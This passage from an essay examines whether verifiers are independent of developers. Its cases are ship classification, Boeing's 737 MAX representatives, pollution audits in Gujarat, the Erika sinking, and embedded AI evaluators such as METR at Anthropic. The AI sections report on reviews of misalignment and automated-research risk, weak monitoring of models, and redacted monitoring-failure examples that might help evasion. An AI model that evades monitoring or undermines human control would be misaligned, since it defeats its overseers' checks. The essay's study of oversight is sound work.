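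How much a shared view matters here depends on who built the ship's positioning system, which DNV does not mention in its account. If Kongsberg built it, the program was made by the developer of the system it tests. The surveyor still judges the results, so the program has replaced only part of the surveyor's work. But the same class rules also allow systems that verify themselves, and there much more would depend on the developer's view.

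### Trust without evidence

People may trust a verifier for reasons unrelated to its evidence. According to research on authority bias cited by Haugen, people expect better decisions from those in formal positions and give their opinions more weight. It is hard to tell whether someone accepts such an opinion out of trust or obedience, but either makes them less likely to ask for the evidence.

A coherent story can have the same effect. Kahneman describes confidence as a feeling that reflects how well information fits together and how easily the mind processes it, so people can feel very confident in a false story if it is coherent. Haugen applies this to the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, which he considers just another coherent story unless objective evidence supports it. He is also wary of claims that a developer followed IEC 61508, a widely respected safety standard,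 because such claims carry authority and make the story seem more coherent. He had seen no evidence on whether following the standard makes systems reliable.

Both effects can favour an algorithmic verifier. People may defer to it because it is a sophisticated machine, and a long record without warnings fits with the belief that the ship is safe. He warns against treating it as a "divine oracle" that nobody can examine.

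Someone who doesn't share the assumptions behind a coherent story about a system is more likely to ask about what the story leaves out. A different viewpoint helps less when people trust a verifier because of its authority. A famous outside body can make people more confident without finding anything new, and developers have an obvious reason to want its name on a certificate.

### How well the argument holds up

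Haugen presents no measurements. He does not compare insider and outsider verifiers on the same system, or describe an accident in which a shared view hid a fault. His main real example of a biased algorithm is SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines used to display its own flights ahead of its competitors'. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, testified that this advantage was the reason for creating the system. Because the airline biased the display on purpose, the example is good evidence that owners bias algorithms in their own favour, and therefore that control matters, but not that well-meaning engineers overlook the same faults because they think alike. Support for that has to come from studies of coincident failure, which measure how often separately written programs fail on the same cases.

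The claim is also too strong if it means insiders miss everything the developer missed. In Sion and April's trial, the building agent's own tests caught most of the planted faults. Many errors are plain slips, such as a limit typed as 20 metres instead of 200, and a colleague with the same view of the ferry could spot them. A different view should help most when the developer has left out a whole class of cases or relied on a false assumption.

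A different view is not always a better one. A surveyor who knows only fishing boats may see the ferry differently and still waste the week. There is also no accepted measure of how differently two people see a ship. Haugen's remedies avoid this problem by requiring a separate organisation, which is easy to check but only an approximate guide to what he wants.

He added three of the ties without argument, but his discussion of bias gives some support to two of them. Groupthink is partly a matter of culture, and loyalty and shared values are close to what he calls ethical attachment. He never returns to the third, education. Engineers with the same training seem likely to make some of the same mistakes, but he gives no reason to think so.

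His employer, DNV, could benefit from both remedies, because they create work for outside verifiers and he names classification societies, of which DNV is one, as suitable. DNV's interest in this market has since grown. Its *AI vendor capability assessment* advertises an "independent third-party audit" of companies that make AI products, and its *Shaping the future of AI assurance* describes the company's investments in start-ups that work on trust in AI. However, his strict definition of a verifier is awkward for DNV, because a vendor audit based on interviews and documents would count only as assessment.

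DNV's *Statement of Impartiality* connects the company's objectivity with avoiding conflicts of interest. This fits the view of independence as control, because a surveyor with no conflicts can still share a customer's assumptions.

### What DNV recommends now

DNV's main guidance on AI is the recommended practice *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (September 2023), which is still the current edition. It explains how to build up knowledge of a system and demonstrate that the system meets its requirements. It does not cover assurance of the organisations involved, including their management systems and work processes. Whether a verifier has ties to the developer depends largely on facts about those organisations, so readers need other sources for much of the answer.

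The framework divides the work into modules, which DNV (2023) described as "allowing each actor to assure their own parts". In *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, Andreas Hafver (2025), who leads a research team at DNV, explains that each party that carries out the process produces an assurance module, and that "assurance contracts" between the parties keep the modules consistent. This is sensible when several companies supply parts of one ship and none of them understands all of it. But consistency is a weak safeguard against a shared blind spot. If the camera maker and the navigation company both assume that there are no paddlers in the harbour, their modules will be consistent even if that assumption is wrong.

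More recent material moves assurance closer to the developer. DNV's *AssuranceOps*, written for AI engineers, proposes building assurance into the automated process they use to train, release and monitor models. Each change to a model would prompt a review of the evidence and the risks. The article's six principles are attention to stakeholders, arguments based on evidence, a view of the whole system, a focus on risk, modularity and coverage of the full life cycle. They do not include a separate verifier. In March, DNV (2026) announced a position paper on AI assurance with four foundations, none of which concerns who does the checking: a model of the whole system, a modular approach to risk, claims linked to evidence, and continuous assurance.

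This guidance improves on the 2019 paper in one respect, because continuous assurance deals with changes after release, including some of the emergent bias that Haugen set aside. A team that updates its evidence whenever a model or harbour changes might notice that a monitor has drifted. But if the same team builds the model, selects the evidence and writes the argument, it could keep its evidence up to date even though nobody has tested the ferry with canoes. DNV's guidance doesn't forbid outside verification, and a customer could add it, but the principles don't call for it.

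Haugen's own later work, *Building Confidence* (2025), also gives independence a smaller role. It divides objectivity into three parts: how people produce the evidence, how they reason about it, and the social processes by which they agree on both. Independence from the developer is one item under reasoning. Haugen drops the terms insider and outsider, the list of ties, and the algorithmic verifiers. He now gives coherence a positive role, recommending that the claims in an argument support each other as well as rest on claims that need no further justification.

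Some of the older idea survives in the social part, where he writes that agreement among experts is stronger when they have different but relevant competence. He also explains that complying with a standard may not be enough for AI, because a standard normally records good industry practice and a new technology may not have any yet. On his later account, agreement about the ferry would be stronger if the panel included a navigator, a software engineer and perhaps someone from the canoe club, even if all of them had read the same standard.

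## Organisational ties: should a verifier work inside the developer?

A verifier inside the developer learns more about the system and reports findings early enough for people to act on them. An outside surveyor who first sees the ferry at its final trials may find that it mistakes canoes for logs, but by then the maker has collected its images, trained its classifier and promised a delivery date. A surveyor who had spent the previous winter in the maker's office could have noticed that the images contained hardly any paddlers when it was still easy to add some.

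The US Air Force came to a similar view from experience. In the early 1990s it told the National Research Council that the further a verification team is from the developers' daily work, the later its findings arrive. It called the relation inversely proportional, but the Council gives no measurements, so this is better read as a rule of thumb. The Air Force also believed that the mere presence of a capable verification team makes developers more careful.

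NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a handbook page that reproduces the agency's verification standard, adds cost as a reason. Verification helps most when its results keep pace with development, because changes cost more once the project has formally fixed a document. NASA therefore has its verifiers attend technical meetings to hear about coming changes. Its verification teams are also orders of magnitude smaller than the development teams and cannot examine everything. Verifiers who hear which parts the developers are struggling with can better choose what to examine. IEEE uses similar reasoning to argue for the integrated form.

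A verifier outside the developer may also be unable to get the data it needs. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues describe a case from Michigan in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The state's auditor, which was independent of the developer, wanted data about an algorithm that the unemployment agency used. The agency depended on an outside developer to answer such requests and failed to supply credible, complete and timely data.

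However, the Air Force was describing verifiers who did not work for the developer. The National Research Council agrees that a developer's own staff already know the system and cost less, and that those who sit in on the same reviews as the developers can report soonest. But it also warns that peer pressure can interfere with timely reporting. Verifiers who work closely with developers therefore find problems sooner but can take longer to report them.

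### How a reporting line distorts evidence

Suppose the surveyor in the maker's office reports to the maker's head of engineering and has time for only 15 of the 40 planned tests. The head of engineering asks for the tests with cargo ships first, because the first customer will operate near a shipping lane, and the surveyor has no time left for the canoe tests. The request is reasonable and every result in the final report is accurate, but a reader can discover the omission only by comparing the report with a plan written before the testing began.

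The next distortion comes when the manager approves the findings. The surveyor writes that the ferry failed to detect the canoe in four runs out of twenty. The manager asks whether the glare that afternoon was typical, and the sentence becomes "reduced performance in unusual light". The manager might be right about the glare, but few managers ask whether the light was unusually good in the sixteen runs that went well. Adverse findings therefore get more scrutiny than favourable ones, and the report becomes more positive even if every edit is defensible.

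Career ambitions can affect findings before the report is written. A surveyor who hopes to move into the engineering department next year may decide that four misses are too few to mention. The manager may not have asked for this or even know about it, so an investigator who later reads all the emails may find no instruction to keep quiet.

Finally, the maker decides who sees the surveyor's findings and in how much detail. The shipowner might receive the full report, the port authority a summary and the public a press release. The maker can mislead the public at this stage even if the surveyor worked freely at every earlier stage.

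Some invented figures illustrate the damage. Suppose one ferry in five has a serious fault, and the surveyor detects such a fault four times in five and never raises a false alarm. If every finding reaches the owner, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious fault from 20% to about 5%. If half of the adverse findings get lost on the way, a clean report lowers it only to 13%. An adverse report is still as strong evidence as before, and may even deserve more trust than an outsider's because it got past people who would have preferred not to see it. A reporting line therefore mostly weakens the evidence from clean reports, which are usually what a developer wants from a verifier.

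### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that an airliner meets US safety rules before airlines can fly it, but it leaves much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. For decades it appointed individual engineers at manufacturers and dealt with them directly. A 2005 rule allows it to grant a whole company an Organization Designation Authorization instead, and Boeing has held one since 2009. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it chose which of its employees would act for the FAA, and those employees worked under Boeing managers. Boeing's authorised organisation had roughly 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen.

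Many of the representatives judged analyses and tests by other Boeing engineers, so they were assessors more than verifiers in Haugen's sense. But a reporting line can distort an assessor's judgement in the same ways as a verifier's.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. One of the report's main themes was "conflicted representation", meaning that representatives had failed to pass on important information to the FAA.

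In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Pilots were usually assumed to respond within four seconds. Several representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A representative agreed. The committee also found that a representative knew that a cockpit alert about disagreeing sensors did not work on many of the aircraft Boeing was delivering, and did not report it.

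This partly supports the argument that verifiers learn more by working inside the developer. People inside Boeing knew about these problems early, and in 2015 one engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. An FAA inspector who visited occasionally would probably have learned less. But what the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew was of little use to the agency unless they passed it on.

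It is harder to establish how much of the silence came from pressure. The committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Both figures are high for people whose job was to act for a regulator. But the survey measured perceptions across the whole company, so it cannot show that pressure caused any particular omission on the MAX, and some representatives may have misjudged what mattered.

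The Transportation Department's inspector general found in a June 2020 timeline that Boeing had not submitted certification documents explaining a significant late change to MCAS. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told investigators they did not. The inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8*, concluded that Boeing's structure did not ensure that the employees who represented the FAA were adequately independent. The audit also criticised the FAA, whose engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash.

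Defenders of delegation cite cost and expertise. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The people who understand a new flight-control system best also usually work for the company building it. In January 2020 a special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary found delegation effective and said the FAA should improve it but keep it.

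The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables, and had accepted Boeing's position. This finding also supports the defence of delegation, because bringing all certification inside the FAA would have removed the representatives' tie to Boeing but left Boeing's influence on FAA managers. The defence is persuasive against abolishing delegation, but it is weaker as a justification for the arrangement in 2012, when the FAA could have kept the representatives at Boeing while having more say over who they were and how they communicated with the agency.

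Congress did roughly this in December 2020, when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve individual representatives at makers of large airliners and makes it unlawful for supervisors there to interfere with their work. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, leaving less room for interference and retaliation. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Retaliation through pay is hard to prove, even though the law forbids interference.

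The FAA still delegates work to Boeing and renewed the company's authorisation for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it also let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. The FAA had taken that task back in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787.

### Outside evaluators inside AI laboratories

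In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, committed to embedding independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators work for other organisations, so they are closer to the "integrated" form in IEEE's table than to the "embedded" form, in which verifiers are the developer's own staff. Their employers decide their pay and promotion, so the AI developers have less influence over their careers than Boeing has over those of its representatives.

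On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluation arrangement, a partnership led by Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to staff, none of which an outsider who receives only a finished model can do. Anthropic pays for the work, although Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

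The second arrangement is with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR staff had started work on 12 August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they stayed for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

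METR may publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can remove some of the evidence behind them. Two press accounts that seem to conflict each describe one part of this arrangement. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

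### The dispute over publication

Laboratories and evaluators had been arguing about this for weeks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared that evaluators would expose trade secrets or take them to rivals.

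In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), Stan summarises the sources as saying that the demand for strict control lasted until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

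IEEE's definition of managerial independence rules out a company's right to sign off reports, at least if the company can refuse. Anthropic's reason for wanting sign-off is understandable, since a newcomer could misread a model's behaviour or fail to recognise confidential information. But a right to comment would correct most misunderstandings without giving the company final approval. It is also odd to apply the rule to newcomers in particular, because they have the least reputation to protect them in a disagreement.

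Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having laboratory employees observe the embedded teams. This could protect secrets but seriously weaken the evidence. An engineer who doubts a safety test may talk freely to an evaluator over lunch but not while a colleague takes notes. Another proposal would prevent evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect rivals from leaks and seems less harmful, but it would make it harder for an evaluator to notice that one laboratory's normal practice is unusual elsewhere.

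Companies have good reason to worry about secrets, because competitors would value knowing how a model was trained, how much computing power it used and how the company monitors it. The same information bears on risk, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it should be public. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and people cannot develop standards if they have to rely on judgements they cannot examine. Her argument is strongest while methods remain unsettled, because two competent evaluators could study the same material and disagree, and a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell how close the call was. Once auditors agree on how to measure something, a reader can accept a certificate without seeing the working.

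### When withheld evidence changes the conclusion

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how much can depend on unpublished material. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

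METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the full public report would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, and would not have known it without a reviewer who had seen more.

This is good evidence for giving verifiers access, but what it implies about Anthropic's motives is less clear. Detailed examples of monitoring failures could help someone evade the monitoring, which is a respectable reason to withhold them from the public, but publishing them would also embarrass Anthropic. The public cannot tell which reason prevailed, and Anthropic made the decision itself. In Haugen's terms, METR was mostly acting as an assessor here, because it judged evidence that Anthropic had produced. If Anthropic had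 withheld the examples from METR as well, METR could have reviewed the remaining material impartially and still reached the wrong conclusion.

Two more publications followed on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's account of the danger that AI might take over AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

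Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of that account. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, said this was more likely to be too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was compatible with the estimate, but it made a quite uncertain figure of nearly two sound safely below two. Only someone with access to both versions could have pointed this out.

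The second publication shows that METR had to accept redactions in return. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

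Such a table is much better than silent cuts, because readers at least learn that the published argument is incomplete and roughly where. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

### Criticism and concessions

METR has used its access to criticise Anthropic. In a review from May, METR (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but called the evidence in the company's report inadequate to establish this. In March, after Anthropic gave it the original version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. It also tried to mark where unpublished evidence had informed its conclusions.

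By METR's own account, the bargaining over access has nevertheless affected what it writes. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment covering several companies, METR let participants leave silently and set itself a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each concession can be defended, but they resemble the small adjustments that the ferry's surveyor makes when the manager asks about the glare. Nobody at METR reports to the companies, but METR needs their cooperation for the next assessment, which gives them some of the influence a manager would have.

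It is to METR's credit that it disclosed this. The disclosure also suggests looking for similar concessions by evaluators who have disclosed none.

More recently, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. On this view, OpenAI's evaluators are credibly independent but have too little access, the reverse of the position of Boeing's representatives.

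### Access without subordination

Access covers what a verifier may see, whom it may question and how early it can start, while subordination covers what the developer can do to the verifier or its findings. The two often occur together because the developer controls the building, but the cases above combine them in different ways.

| Who checks | Access | Developer's power over the findings |
|---|---|---|
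| Boeing's representatives on the 737 MAX | That of an employee | Boeing chose, paid and managed them |
| NASA's independent verifiers | Project documents and technical meetings throughout development | Developers cannot require approval of findings |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can redact evidence, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Firms new to Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, if embedded | Anthropic can review reports and sign them off |

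NASA's standard, at least on paper, comes closest to giving verifiers access without subordinating them to the developer. They join the developer's reviews and meetings but remain independent of its management. NASA can insist on this because it is the customer. AI laboratories have no comparable customer, and they decide which verifiers get access.

Technology can also give a verifier access without putting it under the developer's control. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini model by AVERI, an organisation that audits AI developers. Google never saw AVERI's questions, and AVERI never saw the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, so Google could not prepare the model for the questions or adjust the grades. But the method suits questions put to a finished model, and would not tell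 an evaluator how the model was trained or what worried the engineers. The test also still relied partly on trusting Google. It did not make publication any more independent, since AVERI's report to Google was confidential and no safety score was published.

A contract that promises independence is not enough to show that a verifier is independent, since Boeing's representatives also had a formal duty to the FAA. Records of how the arrangement works in practice would be more convincing. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the verifier list the evidence it needs in a plan before testing begins, and document any later changes. An outsider could then compare the plan with what the developer supplied. NASA tells the staff who oversee its contractors' verifiers to look for warning signs, such as a task that is repeatedly delayed or a verifier that keeps asking for the same access. If an issue disappears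 from the list, they should find out whether someone solved it or just dropped it.

Kalkar and colleagues would also have a neutral arbitrator, rather than the developer, settle disputes over access. Regulators would receive the full findings where they need to act on them, and the public would receive a structured statement of the result and its limits. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a valid result, so a developer could not obtain a pass by withholding information. An arbitrator with the right clearance could have read the examples that Anthropic withheld in October and judged whether security required withholding them. These proposals are untested and would require an arbitrator with considerable technical knowledge, but they address the stage at which METR's independence was weakest.

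A trial could measure the effects of access and subordination separately. Researchers would plant known faults in a system and give it to three teams. The first would work inside the developer and report through the developer's managers. The second would have the same access but report directly to an outside body. The third would test the finished system from outside. Each team would keep a sealed log of everything it noticed. If the inside teams noticed more faults than the outside team, or noticed them sooner, the difference would measure the value of access. If the first team logged as many faults as the second but reported fewer, the gap would measure the effect of subordination.

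The trial would probably understate that effect, because planted faults put nobody's bonus or launch date at risk, and people behave well when they know someone will check the log. Still, the trial would use very little of the money that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest in evaluation, which is at least $1 billion each over five years.

Real cases will be more informative, but only if they involve a serious disagreement. In its reviews of May, October and November, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence and questioned a threshold, but agreed each time that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if an embedded evaluator concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release. The strongest evidence that an evaluator can have access without being subordinate would be one that published such a finding on time, with its main reasons intact, and still worked inside the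 laboratory a year later.

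## Financial ties: who chooses and pays the verifier

A surveyor from a separate firm does not report to the ferry's maker, but the maker may still decide whether the firm has work next year. Money can tie a verifier to a developer in at least five ways. The developer may choose the verifier, pay its fee, cut its budget or buy other services from it, and the verifier's staff may own shares in the developer. IEEE's definition of financial independence covers only the budget.

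### How money changes findings

Letting developers choose their verifiers can distort evidence even if every verifier is honest. Suppose half the surveyors in a port are strict and fail 40% of ferries, while the other half are lenient and fail 10%. All of them believe in their own standards. Makers keep a surveyor who passes their ferry and pick a new one at random after a failure. In the long run, the lenient surveyors do 80% of the work, although no surveyor has changed a judgement and no maker has asked for leniency. Some strict surveyors may then relax their standards once they notice who gets the work.

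The fee affects how much testing a verifier does. A developer that wants only a certificate will take the lowest bid, which usually includes the fewest tests. If the developer can also withhold the last instalment until it has read the report, it can make part of the fee depend on the findings.

Control of the budget matters most when something goes wrong. A surveyor who sees the ferry fail to detect a canoe twice needs more runs to find out why, and has to ask the maker to pay for them even though the results will probably be bad news. If the surveyor expects a refusal and doesn't ask, the report will include two unexplained failures when it could have described the fault behind them.

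A verifier has more to lose by failing a developer that also buys other services from it. If the surveyor's firm also trains the maker's crews for ten times the survey fee, even colleagues who have never seen the ferry have a reason to want it to pass. Auditing rules often restrict such side work. A surveyor who owns shares in the maker also loses money from an unfavourable report, even if someone else chose and paid the firm. Such shareholdings are hard to avoid in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced systems hold equity in the companies that build them, so excluding all of them would leave fewer people able to do the work.

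Any of these ties can weaken evidence even when nobody lies. For example, a surveyor who wants to keep a client can sincerely decide that a borderline result was a fluke.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The experiment tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their inspectors.

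In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a scheme that required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The court foresaw conflicts of interest, so it limited a firm to auditing the same plant for at most three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

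Plants, auditors and the regulator nevertheless all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and some reports sold for as little as 10,000, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator hardly used the reports, and industry went to court to abolish the scheme, arguing that the regulator ignored the reports.

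The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
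- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and only 7% as above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points. They also reported readings just below the limit for some fairly clean plants, probably because writing down a safe number cost less than measuring the real one.

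Auditors may not be to blame for part of the gap. They arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its pollution controls properly on the day and switched them off before the colleges came. But this is unlikely to have put so many readings just under the limit, and it doesn't explain why an audit cost less than taking the measurements.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors still understated pollution, but by nearly 70% less than before. Some readings were still suspicious. For particles, auditors placed 39% of plants just below the limit, while the colleges placed 14% there.

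Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they audited a plant under the new rules. Since the same firms did both kinds of audit, the difference came from the rules and not from the reform attracting better firms. Nor can the extra income have made the firms more accurate in general, since they could have spent it on their other audits too.

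### Cleaner plants, but mainly the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

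The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limits. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Truthful audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the findings were likely to bring severe penalties.

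A tentative calculation put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. The researchers warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and include only part of the cleanup costs. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Which parts of the reform worked?

Random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat checks began together, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. The sample was too small to test them separately. The results don't show whether a company does more harm by choosing its verifier or by paying it.

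The evidence for two parts of the new rules, the accuracy bonus and the repeat checks, is weaker. The bonus began in the second year, when reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations after falling during the first, with no such rise at plants under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus helped, but all the auditors under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed between the two years could explain the rise. The repeat checks may also have had their own effect, because at plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked another of their clients.

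Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could pocket a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. Checks would do little if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. Assigning an auditor would not help if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements. The argument is plausible, but it rests on economic reasoning rather than on the experiment.

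The experiment is also less informative about sincere bias. Bazerman and other researchers had argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The results show that changing incentives can restore a good deal of accuracy, but many of the old readings were probably made up deliberately. A bonus may do less to improve accuracy when an auditor already believes the report is fair.

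### The owner pays the ship's classifier

Ship classification has the same basic payment structure as Gujarat's old system. A shipowner chooses a classification society, pays for its surveys and can later move the ship to another society. Many flag states, the countries where ships are registered, also delegate their required safety inspections to these societies, and the owner pays for those too. The owner usually did not build the ship, but its role here is comparable to the developer's because it maintains the ship and needs the certificate.

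The tanker *Erika*, built in 1975, broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 while carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The spill polluted several hundred kilometres of coast. The *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by CPEM, a French commission on accidents at sea, records that the ship had had eight names, three flags and four classification societies. The last society, Italy's RINA, replaced Bureau Veritas in June 1998 on the advice of the company that managed the ship.

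In February 1998 a RINA surveyor found that parts of the ship's main deck had lost between 18% and 68% of their thickness, and judged the ship unacceptable without major repairs. The manager postponed the transfer. That summer a shipyard in Montenegro repaired the ship while RINA carried out the thorough survey due every five years. RINA then gave the ship its highest class.

CPEM criticised that survey, saying that the parties should have drawn up the list of repairs only after an in-depth inspection and that there was too little time to prepare. It also found that about 7,000 thickness measurements were not enough for a ship of that size and that RINA's surveyor was not always present during the work. In late November 1999, another RINA survey found a corroded ladder and a worn beam in the ballast tanks where the hull later failed. The surveyor asked for new measurements by the end of January,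 and the ship kept its class but sank less than three weeks after the survey.

### Did the fee sink the *Erika*?

CPEM noted repeatedly that the owners paid the people who inspected their ship, but did not conclude that the payments influenced any survey. It attributed the sinking to corrosion and poor maintenance, made worse by the repairs. It also observed that freight rates for such cargoes didn't cover an old ship's costs unless the owner cut maintenance. Its recommendations to classification societies included more comprehensive surveys and handing over the complete file when a ship changes society, but none would change who pays the inspectors.

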